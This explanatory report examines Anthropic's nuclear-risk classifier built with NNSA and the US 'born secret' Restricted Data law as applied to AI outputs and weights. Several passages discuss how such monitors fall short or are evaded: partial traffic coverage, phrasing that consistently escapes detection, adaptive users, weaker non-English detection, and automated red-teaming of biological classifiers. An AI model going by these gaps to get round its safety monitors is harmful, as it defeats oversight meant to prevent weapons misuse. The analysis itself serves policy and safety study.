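After 20 conversations, the chance of at least one detection is about 86%. The calculation assumes that each conversation has an independent chance of detection, so it overstates the chance of catching a user whose way of asking consistently escapes the classifier. Monitoring a sample can still be worthwhile because it could catch a long effort to develop a weapon, though it would probably miss someone who needed only one answer.

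Anthropic's biological safeguards also had a gap in coverage, which lasted from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The filters' accuracy made no difference in conversations they never processed.

### Monitoring or blocking

Some press reports gave the impression that the nuclear classifier blocks dangerous conversations. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) said Anthropic was developing an approach that would block them. TechRadar's *Anthropic will nuke your attempt to use AI to build a nuke* said anyone who asked Claude how to build a nuclear bomb would "fail to get any blueprints".

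Anthropic's announcement describes using the classifier only for monitoring. In it, Anthropic says it built the tools "needed to monitor" for nuclear risk and was running the classifier on part of Claude's traffic. It also says the classifier can identify concerning queries in real time, which would make blocking possible, but does not say it uses the classifier that way. Partial coverage also makes more sense for monitoring, because a blocker would not stop concerning queries in the conversations it didn't cover.

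Anthropic's classifiers can have other uses. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), published the same month, explains what the company can do when one detects a violation:

- It can add instructions that steer Claude's reply away from harm.
- In a narrow set of cases, it can stop Claude from replying at all.
- It can investigate the account, and then warn the user or close the account.

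Anthropic does not say which of these responses a nuclear flag can trigger. TechRadar's prediction could still be right, because Claude might refuse to answer or another safeguard might block the reply.

On the published evidence, the classifier built with NNSA monitors conversations and does not itself block them. Anthropic already had other classifiers that do. It says the stricter protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, called AI Safety Level 3, include real-time classifiers "trained to block uses of concern" and more powerful ones that look for attempts to get around the safeguards. These protections cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Anthropic says biological weapons were a major initial focus, so it is unclear how much nuclear content the blocking classifiers cover.

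How many false positives are acceptable depends on whether the classifier monitors or blocks. A false flag from a monitor takes up a reviewer's time and reduces the user's privacy somewhat, while a false flag from a blocker denies the user an answer. Anthropic sometimes accepts blocking benign requests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, says that Fable's cybersecurity classifiers will keep blocking some of them. Because Fable had become better at cyberattacks, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin while it worked on the classifiers.

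### Nuclear risk in Anthropic's 2026 reports

The September system card has sections on chemical and biological weapons, autonomy and cybersecurity, but none on nuclear weapons. It presents real-time classifiers as a protection against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, also describes weapons evaluations only for chemical and biological risks. The table of contents in the card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, lists one heading for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

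Anthropic's two main safety policies also differ in whether they cover nuclear threats. The Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, has weapons thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons. The Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, sets out how Anthropic meets legal requirements such as California's SB 53, an AI transparency law. It also covers nuclear and radiological threats, according to Anthropic's summary of its commitments, updated in July 2026.

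Anthropic still has a formal process for assessing nuclear risk, although its latest system card has no separate section for nuclear results. The company does not appear to have published new error rates for the nuclear classifier since August 2025. It has released several generations of Claude since then, and users may now ask for help in ways that the original prompts did not cover.

### Measurements that are still missing

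The most important missing figures are the error rates on real conversations. Anthropic could estimate precision by having staff check a random sample of flags. Measuring how many concerning conversations the classifier misses is much harder. In the example with 10 million conversations, it misses about five, so a reviewer who read 100,000 unflagged conversations at random would have about a 5% chance of finding at least one of them. Sumers and colleagues also point out that having people read unflagged conversations raises privacy concerns and is impractical at the scale of a modern AI service.

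Planting test conversations in the traffic would be more practical. Anthropic's red-teamers did this by accident. If the company did it deliberately and counted how many the classifier missed, it could publish a detection rate without anyone reading more of the public's conversations.

People may also disagree about which real conversations are concerning. According to The Next Web, the biological cases in Anthropic's 2026 report on misuse involved working scientists, and the company did not claim that any of them intended harm. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence, called judgements about such cases "incredibly nuanced". A nuclear engineer's questions could be just as hard to judge. If two informed reviewers would label the same conversation differently, the classifier's error rate depends partly on whose label counts as correct.

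Anthropic has also published no results for the nuclear classifier against adaptive users, who change their approach after each failure. The published detection rate doesn't measure this, because it came from a fixed set of prompts. Anthropic has run adaptive tests on its biological classifiers, first by paying outsiders to look for weaknesses and then by building an automated system to do the same. In October 2026, it reported that the automated system had matched or beaten the best human result in all 24 comparisons. The system took one or two days to do work that had taken people weeks or months. The nuclear classifier may be easier or harder to evade than the biological ones.

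The classifier's performance in languages other than English is also unknown, because Anthropic has not said which languages its test prompts used. Claude is multilingual, and many of the people a nuclear monitor is meant to find may not write in English. If the classifier detected 95% of concerning conversations in English but only 60% in another language, testing only in English would miss this serious weakness.

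Nobody outside the partnership has published a replication of the results. NNSA checked the labels, but it also wrote the risk indicators and helped refine the classifier. A more independent test would use experts from a national laboratory who took no part in the project. They could write new prompts without showing them to Anthropic beforehand, run them through the classifier, and publish the number of prompts and the error rates for each language while keeping the prompts private.

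## Restricted Data as information secret from its creation

The secrecy that shaped the classifier project comes from the Atomic Energy Act. The Act defines Restricted Data as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to produce energy. Special nuclear material means plutonium, enriched uranium and uranium-233, so it includes ordinary reactor fuel as well as bomb material. Data leaves the category only when the government declassifies or removes it.

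The Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data applies regardless of who produced the data, whether anyone marked it secret, or what harm its release would do. Lawyers therefore call such information "born secret" or "born classified", although neither phrase is in the Act. Taken literally, the doctrine makes a weapon principle secret as soon as a physicist works it out, even if the physicist is alone at home and no one in the government knows about it.

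Most US government secrets, such as diplomatic cables and intelligence reports, are national security information. They become secret only when an official classifies them under an executive order, and their secrecy often ends automatically on a set date. Restricted Data stays secret until an official acts to release it.

| | National security information | Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive Order 13526 | Atomic Energy Act |
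| How secrecy begins | An authorised official decides that release would damage national security | The information falls within the Act's definition |
| Work by private citizens | Outside the system unless the government owns or controls it | Inside the definition |
| How secrecy ends | Often automatically, after a set time or event | Only when an authorised official declassifies it |
| Last appeal within the government on a declassification request | A panel drawn from several agencies | DOE itself |

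Two related categories have confusing names. Formerly Restricted Data is still secret, but DOE and the Defense Department have removed it from the Restricted Data category because it mainly concerns the military use of weapons. Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information concerns other countries' nuclear programmes, and DOE and the Director of National Intelligence have removed it from the Restricted Data category so that intelligence agencies can use it more easily.

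### From the 1946 Act to the 1954 revision

Congress created the category of Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which transferred the wartime bomb project from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. An early draft of the act had a section on the "dissemination" of information. During the debate in Congress, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had sought atomic secrets, and in the final version the section was about the "control" of information instead.

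The 1946 definition covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. The Commission could release data if publication would not harm the common defence and security.

Such a broad rule was less strange in 1946 than it looks now, because the government owned all the fissionable material and the plants that made it, and nearly everyone who knew much about weapons worked for the government or its contractors. In practice, "all data" mostly meant the government's own data, though Congress did not write that limit into the Act.

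The 1954 Act ended much of this monopoly. President Eisenhower wanted private companies to build reactors and friendly countries to share in civil nuclear technology, and neither could happen if all reactor data stayed secret. Congress let the Commission license private reactors and told it to declassify whatever could be published without "undue risk" to the common defence and security. This test was looser than the 1946 one because it let the Commission accept some risk. Congress also added "design" to the weapons part of the definition and created the process for moving data into other categories.

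The revision released much information but kept the basic rule. It also made conflicts over private work more likely, because companies now had reasons to do their own nuclear research.

The Commission's power over Restricted Data eventually passed to the Department of Energy (DOE), which issued detailed rules for the whole government in 1997 as Part 1045 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. DOE's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) rewrote them. The 1997 rules were meant partly to make the system more open, but the public showed limited interest. In 2018, DOE dropped one annual report because it had received only one request for it in two decades.

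### How DOE decides whether new information is secret

The current rules are in *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*, Part 1045 of the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online copy of federal regulations. Under these rules, new information that falls within the definition is presumed to be Restricted Data until the Director of DOE's Office of Classification decides whether it is.

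When a laboratory employee writes a report containing something new, a reviewer trained in security classification looks for guidance that covers it. If neither the reviewer nor the agency official in charge of Restricted Data can find any, the official sends the report to the Director, who has 30 days to check whether existing guidance applies. If none does, the Director must decide within 90 days of receiving the report. Until then, the agency must protect the report at least as Secret Restricted Data. Secret is the middle of three classification levels.

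To keep the information secret permanently, the Director must find that it meets the definition and that its unauthorised release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk to the common defence and security. Some of the seven criteria in the rules concern harm, such as whether the information would significantly help an adversary build a weapon, help terrorists, expose US weapons to countermeasures or damage foreign relations. Others concern whether publication would benefit public debate, education, the economy or the government's own programmes. The Director must also consider whether the information is already so widely known that classifying it would cast doubt on the whole classification system.

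If significant doubt remains, the Director cannot make the information secret. Officials also may not use secrecy to hide lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. Part 1045 gives the Director a starting point by listing subjects that DOE generally presumes to be secret or unclassified.

These rules are milder than the phrase "born secret" suggests. Under the Act, everything within the definition is Restricted Data until the government removes it, but Part 1045 requires a finding of risk before new information can stay in the category. As DOE applies the doctrine, new nuclear information is presumed secret from its creation, and the Director may later lift that presumption.

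The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must decide whether information generated in the United States without a government contract is Restricted Data. They must make the decision in writing and cannot delegate it. DOE must then publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, but the notice need not reveal any details.

It is unclear what status such work has before the Secretary decides. Suppose an engineer with no government ties makes a discovery on Monday, emails it to a colleague on Wednesday, and learns on Friday that the Secretary has declared it Restricted Data. Wednesday's email contained Restricted Data if the information was born secret, but not if it became secret only when the Secretary signed. The presumption for new information supports the first reading. Part 1045 gives some support to the second by providing that DOE "may classify" private information,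 which suggests that it is not yet secret. The two sections on private work set no deadline for the decision, so the uncertainty could last a long time.

Part 1045 has a narrow exception for information "widely disseminated in the open literature". It limits the Director's power to classify new information in a subject that DOE has already declassified. In other subjects, wide publication is one of the seven criteria the Director must weigh.

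Restricted Data that someone publishes without permission remains Restricted Data, so a fact can be in a public library and still be legally secret. However, DOE will consider declassifying the information if the disclosure is authoritative or credible enough.

Two or more unclassified facts can produce a classified statement when someone combines them in a specific way. The rules call this association. For example, a parcel number on one list and a customer's name on another may each be harmless until someone matches them. Compilation applies when a large number of often similar pieces of information become more valuable through their selection, arrangement or completeness. A trained reviewer can classify a compilation if DOE's guidance covers it, and otherwise the Director may decide. Association and compilation matter most to people who work only from public sources, because the combination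 may be the only secret in their work.

The "no comment" policy bars people with access to Restricted Data from confirming that something in the open literature is secret or that it is technically accurate, which is why NNSA's experts could not grade Claude's answers for Anthropic. It also means an author who has inadvertently written something secret may not be able to find out which part is secret.

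### The change flagged in July 2026

On 9 and 13 July 2026, the eCFR carried a notice that Part 1045 had changed in the previous two weeks. The text of the rules does not appear to have changed. The notice probably relates to an amendment that DOE withdrew before it took effect.

In April 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Energy (DOE) and other agencies to put expiry dates on many of their energy regulations. DOE's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), issued on 29 May, would have done this for 28 parts of its rules. Most would have expired after a year, but DOE gave Part 1045 and six others five years because they help protect its staff, sites, materials and information. A new section, 1045.226, would have made Part 1045 expire on 13 July 2031 unless DOE extended it.

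DOE expected little controversy over the amendment, so it used a fast procedure that it had promised to abandon if it received significant objections. It received such objections, and one commenter argued that rules could lapse even if DOE never held the promised consultations. DOE withdrew the amendment on 9 July, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), but an identical proposal is still pending.

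The table of contents in the eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* for 13 July still ended at section 1045.225, so the new section was never added. By 10 August the notice was gone, and the eCFR's *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)* for that date has the same wording as before on private work, leaks and the "no comment" policy.

If the pending proposal succeeds and Part 1045 one day expires, Restricted Data would still exist, because Congress defined it in the Act. But DOE's procedures in Part 1045 would disappear, including several that protect the public: the Secretary's personal decision on private work, the rule about significant doubt and the ban on using secrecy to avoid embarrassment.

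### Penalties and injunctions

Section 224 of the Act makes it a crime for a person with certain states of mind to communicate Restricted Data. It applies to anyone who has the information, lawfully or unlawfully, not only to officials who have promised to keep it secret.

Someone who communicates Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or give an advantage to any foreign nation, whether or not it is an enemy, can go to prison for life. The maximum is ten years if the person only has "reason to believe" that the data will be used in one of those ways. The same penalties apply to attempts and conspiracies.

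This mental element narrows the doctrine considerably. Section 224 does not make it a crime to work out a secret, or to tell someone about it without the required intent or reason to expect harm. But the section does not expressly require the speaker to know that the information is Restricted Data. A warning from DOE can help prove the offence, because an author who publishes after receiving one will find it harder to deny having had reason to expect harm.

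Section 227 creates a separate offence for current and former officials, contractors and licensees who disclose Restricted Data to someone they know or have reason to believe is not authorised to receive it. The offence applies even if they expect no harm, but the only penalty is a fine.

Under section 232, the government can also ask a court for an injunction when it believes that someone has violated the Act or is about to. In one respect, this threatens a publisher more than prosecution does, because the court can block an article before publication. Lawyers call this prior restraint, and American courts are more hostile to it than to almost any other limit on speech.

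### The Princeton student

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, wrote a physics paper on designing an atomic bomb. He worked from public sources and wanted to show that terrorists could do the same. His supervisor, the physicist Freeman Dyson, gave him an A. The press called Phillips the "A-Bomb Kid". In 1977 he reported that a Pakistani official had tried to get a copy of the paper.

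The paper concerned the design of atomic weapons, so the definition, taken literally, made it Restricted Data as soon as he wrote it. His use of public sources would not have changed that, since Congress made no exception for them.

Accounts conflict about what the government did with the paper. In popular retellings, the FBI confiscated it, and in some, officials also declared it secret. But the government did not prosecute Phillips, and no court ruled on whether his paper was Restricted Data. The story is weak evidence that the government can make a student's own work secret, though people often tell it as proof.

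The case shows how much a conviction depends on the mental element. Phillips gave his paper to a professor for a grade, and a prosecutor would have struggled to prove that he had reason to expect harm to the United States or an advantage to a foreign nation. If he had sent the same pages to the Pakistani official, that would have been much easier to prove.

### The Progressive case

Three years later, the government did go to court. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a security clearance, had explained how a hydrogen bomb works in an article for The Progressive, a political magazine in Wisconsin. He had read public documents, visited weapons plants and interviewed people in the industry. He believed secrecy kept the public from debating nuclear weapons properly, and he wanted to show how little of the secret was left.

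DOE received the draft and told the magazine that parts of it were Restricted Data. The department offered to help rewrite the article without those parts, but the editors refused. On 9 March 1979, federal district judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication.

The magazine argued that the article contained only what a diligent reporter could find in public sources. The government replied that some of the article's concepts were not public, and that nobody had disclosed the most important ones together. It also claimed more broadly that it could restrict even information from public sources if combining it created a grave and immediate danger. This claim is close to the idea of association in today's Part 1045, but it was being applied to a journalist who had never worked for the government.

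Warren granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industrial effort. But he accepted that it contained important concepts he could not find in the public record, and that it could help a medium-sized country get a hydrogen bomb sooner. He also held that publishing in a magazine counts as "communicating" data under the Act.

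The government's main obstacle was the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren distinguished that case because the Pentagon Papers were about past events, the government had not shown convincingly how they would damage national security, and no statute had specifically authorised an injunction. He thought that wrongly ruling for the magazine might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", whereas wrongly ruling for the government would only restrict the freedom of the press. A preliminary injunction is temporary, however, and he had not yet held a trial.

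The government's position weakened over the following months. In May, a researcher working for the defence found weapon reports on the public shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government said it had declassified them by mistake, and Warren refused to lift the injunction. In July, the Supreme Court declined to make the appeals court move faster, partly because the defendants had contributed to the delay.

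The appeals court heard arguments on 13 September. Three days later, a small newspaper in Madison published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer interested in nuclear weapons. The letter contained much of the same information as Morland's article. The government dropped its case the next day, because an injunction could no longer keep the information from the public. The Progressive published the article in its November issue, and the government prosecuted neither Morland nor Hansen.

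The appeals court never decided whether Warren was right. His opinion remains the main judicial authority for using the Act against a private author, but it does not bind other courts. Supporters of the doctrine can point out that a judge who saw the secret evidence found the danger serious enough to justify prior restraint, while critics can respond that the government kept the information secret for only six months after the injunction and that the lawsuit publicized which article contained it.

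### The SILEX process

The third case concerned making nuclear material rather than designing weapons. The Australian company Silex Systems developed SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers, to make reactor fuel commercially. USEC, a US enrichment company, bought a licence to it in 1996.

SILEX, a privately developed enrichment technology, is the best-known example of DOE classifying private information as Restricted Data. DOE reportedly declared parts of the technology Restricted Data in 2001. Enrichment fell within the definition because it produces special nuclear material, and the 1997 version of Part 1045 already had a section on private information.

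Nobody challenged the decision in court. The companies had good reasons not to, because they needed US licences to build a plant and did not want to publish the trade secret that was their main asset. A 1999 agreement between the United States and Australia to cooperate on the technology also reduced the problem of applying American secrecy law to Australian inventors.

SILEX shows that DOE can make private work secret and that a commercial project can continue afterwards. In 2012, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a plant that would use the process, although it was never built. But the case is weak evidence of what would happen if the inventor were a scientist who wanted to publish, or a company whose rivals would benefit from its silence.

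### The constitutional dispute

The First Amendment forbids Congress to make laws "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press". The objection to the born-secret doctrine can be set out in four steps:

1. Communicating one's own ideas, or facts from public sources, is normally protected speech.
2. The government may punish or prevent such speech only for a very strong reason, and prior restraint needs the strongest reason of all.
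3. The Act's definition covers all data on its subjects, including data that is harmless, already public or produced by private citizens.
4. The Act therefore restricts speech without showing in each case that there is a strong enough reason.

Critics add that the law is too vague. Much of the guidance that defines Restricted Data in detail is secret, and the "no comment" policy prevents anyone who has read it from helping. A careful author may have no way to learn what is restricted except by submitting a draft to DOE, which is close to asking the government's permission to publish.

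The government's best reply is to the third step. The definition is broad, but to convict someone under section 224 for speaking about its subjects, prosecutors must also prove intent or reason to believe that the data will be used to cause harm or help a foreign nation. A judge can require proof of serious danger before granting an injunction, as Warren did. DOE can add that its rules now require a finding of undue risk before new information stays secret. On this view, officials use the definition to know where to look for danger, while other parts of the law determine when they may act.

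The government also argues that nuclear weapons are exceptional. Even judges who strongly defended the press in the Pentagon Papers case accepted that some disclosures could be dangerous enough to stop. A technical account of a hydrogen bomb is more likely to be that dangerous than a history of a war, and Warren saw no reason why the public needed such details to debate nuclear policy.

Morland disagreed with that last point. He argued that citizens who do not understand how the weapons work have to defer to officials on where the factories are, what they do to the environment and whether new designs need testing. Some technical knowledge does matter for such debates, but his argument is much stronger for general explanations than for the detailed specifications that would help a weapons engineer most.

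The reply about the mental element also carries more weight in a prosecution than in a prior restraint case. To convict, the government has to convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt after the speech has occurred, whereas a single judge deciding on an injunction has to predict the harm, often from evidence that the author cannot see. The Progressive's lawyers needed security clearances to read parts of the court record.

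The least controversial use of the Act is against people who learn secrets through government work. Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a former Los Alamos physicist, pleaded guilty in 2013 to offering Restricted Data to an undercover FBI agent who posed as a Venezuelan official. Jonathan Toebbe, a Navy engineer, and his wife Diana pleaded guilty in 2022 to conspiring to sell Restricted Data about submarine reactors to a foreign country. Because the defendants had government secrets or had worked where they could learn them, no court in these cases had to decide whether a private person's own idea can be born secret.

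There is little evidence on that question. Phillips never went to court, the SILEX companies accepted DOE's decision, and the Progressive case ended before an appeals court could rule. The government does not appear to have convicted anyone under the Act for publishing something they had worked out independently from public sources. The doctrine has been law for eighty years, but only one district judge's preliminary ruling supports applying it to private citizens.

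## Whether the law decides what an AI system may say about nuclear weapons

No court appears to have applied the born-secret doctrine to an AI system. DOE's rules on Restricted Data, in Part 1045, do not mention AI, and DOE does not appear to have published guidance on commercial models' answers. This leaves open whether an AI system can produce Restricted Data, though it probably can in some cases. It also leaves open whether a classifier like Anthropic's should use Restricted Data as its boundary. It should not, even if Congress made it certain whether AI systems can produce Restricted Data.

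### The argument that AI can produce Restricted Data

Two Princeton researchers, Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, argue that the Atomic Energy Act may already apply to AI models. Their argument has five premises:

1. Information is Restricted Data because of its subject, so it doesn't matter whether a government laboratory, a student or a machine produced it.
2. A new synthesis of public sources can be Restricted Data, as the judge accepted in the Progressive case.
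3. A model that gives such information to a user communicates it.
4. If people can retrieve the information from a model's weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), weights that a developer publishes may themselves be secret.
5. A developer that has warned the public about nuclear risks from AI had reason to believe that the information could cause harm.

Zhang and Henderson conclude that there is a "high chance" of liability when a model gives out such information, even if every source was public. They add that the government could subpoena a developer to evaluate its model's outputs, and could seek an injunction before a release. In their view, the Act may already prevent developers from releasing some capable models.

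The first premise is the most secure, since the Act's definition does not mention an author. Part 1045 defines information as facts, data or knowledge, not the medium that holds them. Its definition of a "person" includes individuals, companies and governments, but not software. So an AI system could produce Restricted Data, but any legal duty would fall on the company that runs it or on the user.

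The procedure also depends on who the user is. Suppose Claude works out the same new fact about weapons for a physicist at Livermore and for a hobbyist at home. The physicist works under a government contract, so a trained reviewer would examine the result, and the laboratory would have to protect it as secret until DOE decided. The hobbyist's result is private information, which only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify, in writing. Neither official could classify answers one by one for a system with millions of users, but they could make a decision about the underlying fact, which would then cover every answer that contained it.

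An AI system also makes errors confidently, and it might describe a weapon design that would never work. DOE's test for classifying new information is whether its release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk, and a useless design would rarely meet it, though "all data concerning" weapon design might include one if read literally. Because of the "no comment" policy, the company could not easily find out whether its model had described a workable design or a useless one.

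### Answers built from public sources

The second premise covers several situations that the law treats differently. A model might do any of the following:

- **Repeat declassified information.** This is not Restricted Data, however alarming it sounds.
- **Repeat a secret that someone leaked.** The leak did not declassify the information, so a model that learned it from a public website could still communicate Restricted Data.
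- **Combine unclassified facts.** The result can be secret if the combination amounts to a classified statement.
- **Work out something new.** DOE presumes that new information within the definition is Restricted Data until it decides otherwise.

The exception for information "widely disseminated in the open literature" would not help a developer much, even on subjects that DOE has already declassified, because a model's new synthesis is almost by definition not yet in the literature.

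There is some evidence that models can produce controlled information in response to straightforward questions. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests by the Law Reform Institute of models from four leading US developers. The institute worked with an expert on the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which restrict the export of technical data about military equipment. Every model produced information that would probably be controlled in at least one category of equipment. The testers did not build anything to check that the answers were correct, and they kept the categories private, so the result is weak evidence about nuclear weapons in particular.

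Unlike the Atomic Energy Act, those export rules have exclusions for public information. Even so, Just Security argues that a model's answer may fall outside the exclusions, because its synthesis of public information may never have been published and because replying to one user doesn't publish the answer to everyone. If that is right, a developer can't rely on the public origin of its training data under either body of law.

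Precedent supports punishing the synthesis of public facts much less than the text of the Act does. Zhang and Henderson rely on the preliminary ruling in the Progressive case and on the Princeton student's paper. They say the government classified the paper, but accounts differ on whether it did. Neither case shows that a court would punish a company for an answer assembled from public facts, so "high chance" overstates the risk of liability.

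### Who communicates an answer

If a model gives a user a secret, someone has to be responsible for communicating it. Export law raises a similar question because it places duties on the "exporter". Just Security argues that the foreign user can't be the exporter of an answer, because the user receives it. The best candidate is the company that built the model and gave the user access, because it decides which safeguards to install and who can use the model.

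The same reasoning fits the Atomic Energy Act fairly well. A company that runs a model controls the service that sends the answer, and the judge in the Progressive case readily treated a magazine's publication as communication. But nobody at an AI company reads an answer before the user does, as a magazine's editors read an article before printing it. That difference is more relevant to what the company knew than to whether communication took place.

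Part 1045 also requires anyone who "generates or possesses matter that potentially contains" Restricted Data to have DOE review it before releasing it to the public. "Matter" includes electronic data in any form. If DOE applied this rule to AI, a developer would arguably need its permission to publish the weights of a model that could reveal weapon secrets. A newspaper or physics department would arguably also need permission to publish a manuscript that might contain Restricted Data.

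It is hard to see how DOE could enforce this against a company that has no government contract. Under the eCFR text, misconduct that causes information to be misclassified can lead to civil or criminal penalties, but other breaches of the rules can lead only to administrative sanctions, such as a reprimand or dismissal. DOE can't reprimand a private AI company's staff, so it would have to rely on a prosecution or an injunction under the Act itself.

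### Whether model weights can be secret

Zhang and Henderson distinguish open-weight models, which anyone can download, from closed ones, which the developer runs on its own servers. If people can retrieve nuclear secrets from open weights, the whole model may be "born secret" from the moment training encoded the information, or perhaps only the weights responsible for that information. They suggest that if a developer can filter a closed model's answers, only the answers might be secret.

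DOE's definitions give this some support. They define "classified matter" as anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information, and a file of model weights that reliably reproduced a secret document would reveal it.

But the distinction between open and closed weights doesn't follow from the definition. If the open copy of a model contains Restricted Data, so does an identical copy behind a filter on the developer's servers, just as a secret report is still secret when it is locked in a safe. The developer would then be storing secrets on commercial computers, where employees without security clearances could reach them. Filters do affect whether the developer communicates a secret to the public, so the distinction makes more sense as part of the case for liability than as a test of what is secret.

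Retrieving a fact also differs from deriving one. A model that has memorised a leaked document and can recite it contains the secret in an ordinary sense. A model that has never seen the document might still work out the same conclusion from physics over a long series of questions. It contains the secret only in the sense that a good physicist's education does, and the questions may have supplied much of the answer. Zhang and Henderson limit their claim about weights to information that people can retrieve, and treat systems that could reconstruct secrets through their own research as a separate, unsettled problem.

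If a model counted as Restricted Data because it could derive a secret, any sufficiently capable general model might qualify, even one that nobody had ever asked about weapons. A court would probably hesitate to accept that result without clearer instructions from Congress. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) explains that courts now expect explicit authority from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political significance, and no longer defer to an agency's own reading of its powers. It argues that no agency currently has authority to restrict the release of open-weight models in general. DOE could reply that Congress gave it explicit authority over nuclear weapons data, but that argument would be much stronger for an order about a specific secret than for one that blocked an entire model because a tiny part of its knowledge might be secret.

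Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text that people create with AI models but probably does not protect the models' weights, because weights instruct a computer and don't express anything to a reader. The question is unsettled, and the 1990s encryption case they discuss is not binding. If they are right, weights fit the Act's definition less easily than answers do, but a developer would have a weaker free-speech defence for publishing weights.

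### What a developer would have to know

The fifth premise is the weakest. It concerns the requirement that prosecutors prove intent or reason to expect harm. Zhang and Henderson point out that the judge in the Progressive case largely took this element for granted once he had found the article dangerous. They suggest that a court could do the same with a developer, especially one that had predicted the danger. As an example of such a prediction, they quote Anthropic's October 2024 statement that frontier models were "substantially closer" to posing real chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

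That statement concerned a broad class of models and four kinds of weapon. It doesn't show that Anthropic had reason to expect harm from a specific answer to a specific person. The Progressive's editors, by contrast, were dealing with a single article, and DOE had told them by letter which parts were secret. The ruling was also a preliminary one in a civil case, so it is weak evidence of what a jury would decide in a criminal trial.

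Treating general warnings as proof of guilty knowledge would also be bad for safety, because a developer that tested its models and published its concerns would face more legal risk than one that never tested its models.

If NNSA told a developer that a model was revealing a weapon secret and the developer released the model unchanged, prosecutors could use the warning as evidence that the developer knew, as they could against an author whom DOE had warned. Government red-teaming therefore creates legal risk even as it reduces practical risk, because it can turn a vague worry into a specific warning. Export law is harsher because, as Just Security notes, civil liability for violations is strict, so a developer could be liable even when a user tricked the model into answering.

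The premises support a narrower conclusion than Zhang and Henderson draw. Some AI answers can probably be Restricted Data, and a developer that knowingly let a model give them out could face an injunction or prosecution. The Act doesn't clearly make general-purpose models secret, and it is unlikely to make developers criminally liable for answers they didn't foresee.

Zhang and Henderson want the government to replace this uncertainty with published thresholds and a clear process for evaluating models. They note that private conversations with officials may work for a few large companies but not for the smaller developers that will reach the same capabilities later. So far, developers have made some of the most important decisions themselves. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it considered one of its models too powerful for general release. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be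 Released* (Forrest, 2026) described this as a first.

### Whether states can regulate nuclear answers

Zhang and Henderson also argue that the Act may prevent states from regulating what AI models reveal about nuclear weapons. Under a doctrine called field preemption, a state can't regulate a subject that Congress has reserved for the federal government, even if the state's rule agrees with the federal one. Their main example is California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. It would have made developers liable if a model supplied novel or non-public information that led directly to mass casualties from a nuclear or other weapon. They argue that the Act already regulates that kind of information and has no savings clause, a provision that preserves state authority.

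The Supreme Court's decisions on the Act give states more room than this suggests. In 1983, in a case brought by Pacific Gas & Electric, the court held that the federal government alone regulates nuclear safety, but let California halt new reactors for economic reasons. A year later, in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee*, it held that federal law did not bar punitive damages under state law against a company that processed plutonium. A limited savings clause in section 274 of the Act also preserves states' power to regulate for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards.

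None of those decisions was about information, so they don't settle the matter. A state law that listed the nuclear facts a model must not reveal would be the most vulnerable, because it would duplicate the federal government's decisions about secrecy and might reveal some of them. A law like SB 1047, which would have imposed liability after a harm occurred, is closer to the one in *Silkwood*. Laws that require developers to publish their safety plans, such as California's SB 53, are further still from anything the Atomic Energy Act controls. SB 53 counts expert-level help with a nuclear weapon as a catastrophic risk but excludes information that is already public in a similar form, an exclusion the Act does not make.

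Congress has separately considered preempting nearly all kinds of state AI laws. According to LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, the House passed a moratorium on these laws in May 2025, but the final bill left it out. In November, congressional Republicans tried to add a preemption provision to the annual defence bill. If Zhang and Henderson are right about field preemption, federal control over nuclear information does not depend on Congress passing any such measure.

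### What DOE presumes to be secret

Even if every Restricted Data answer were plainly illegal, a developer would still have to decide which conversations its classifier should flag. Section 1045.80 is the most detailed public description of where DOE draws its own boundary. The eCFR's *What are the classification and declassification presumptions?* lists six areas that DOE generally presumes to be Restricted Data and fourteen that it generally presumes to be unclassified. Many of them come in pairs:

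| Subject | Presumed Restricted Data | Presumed unclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Detailed designs, specifications and functional descriptions, even of retired weapons | General effects of nuclear weapons |
| Materials | Properties under the conditions of a nuclear explosion, if mainly useful for weapons | Most properties of uranium and plutonium under standard conditions |
| Production | Details of critical steps or components | General descriptions and theory of operation |
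| Reactors | Features found only in military reactors, especially naval ones | Civilian power reactors |
| The US arsenal | Deployments, yields, capabilities and vulnerabilities | The time, place and approximate yield of nuclear tests |

Basic science is also presumed unclassified, including physics, chemistry and engineering.

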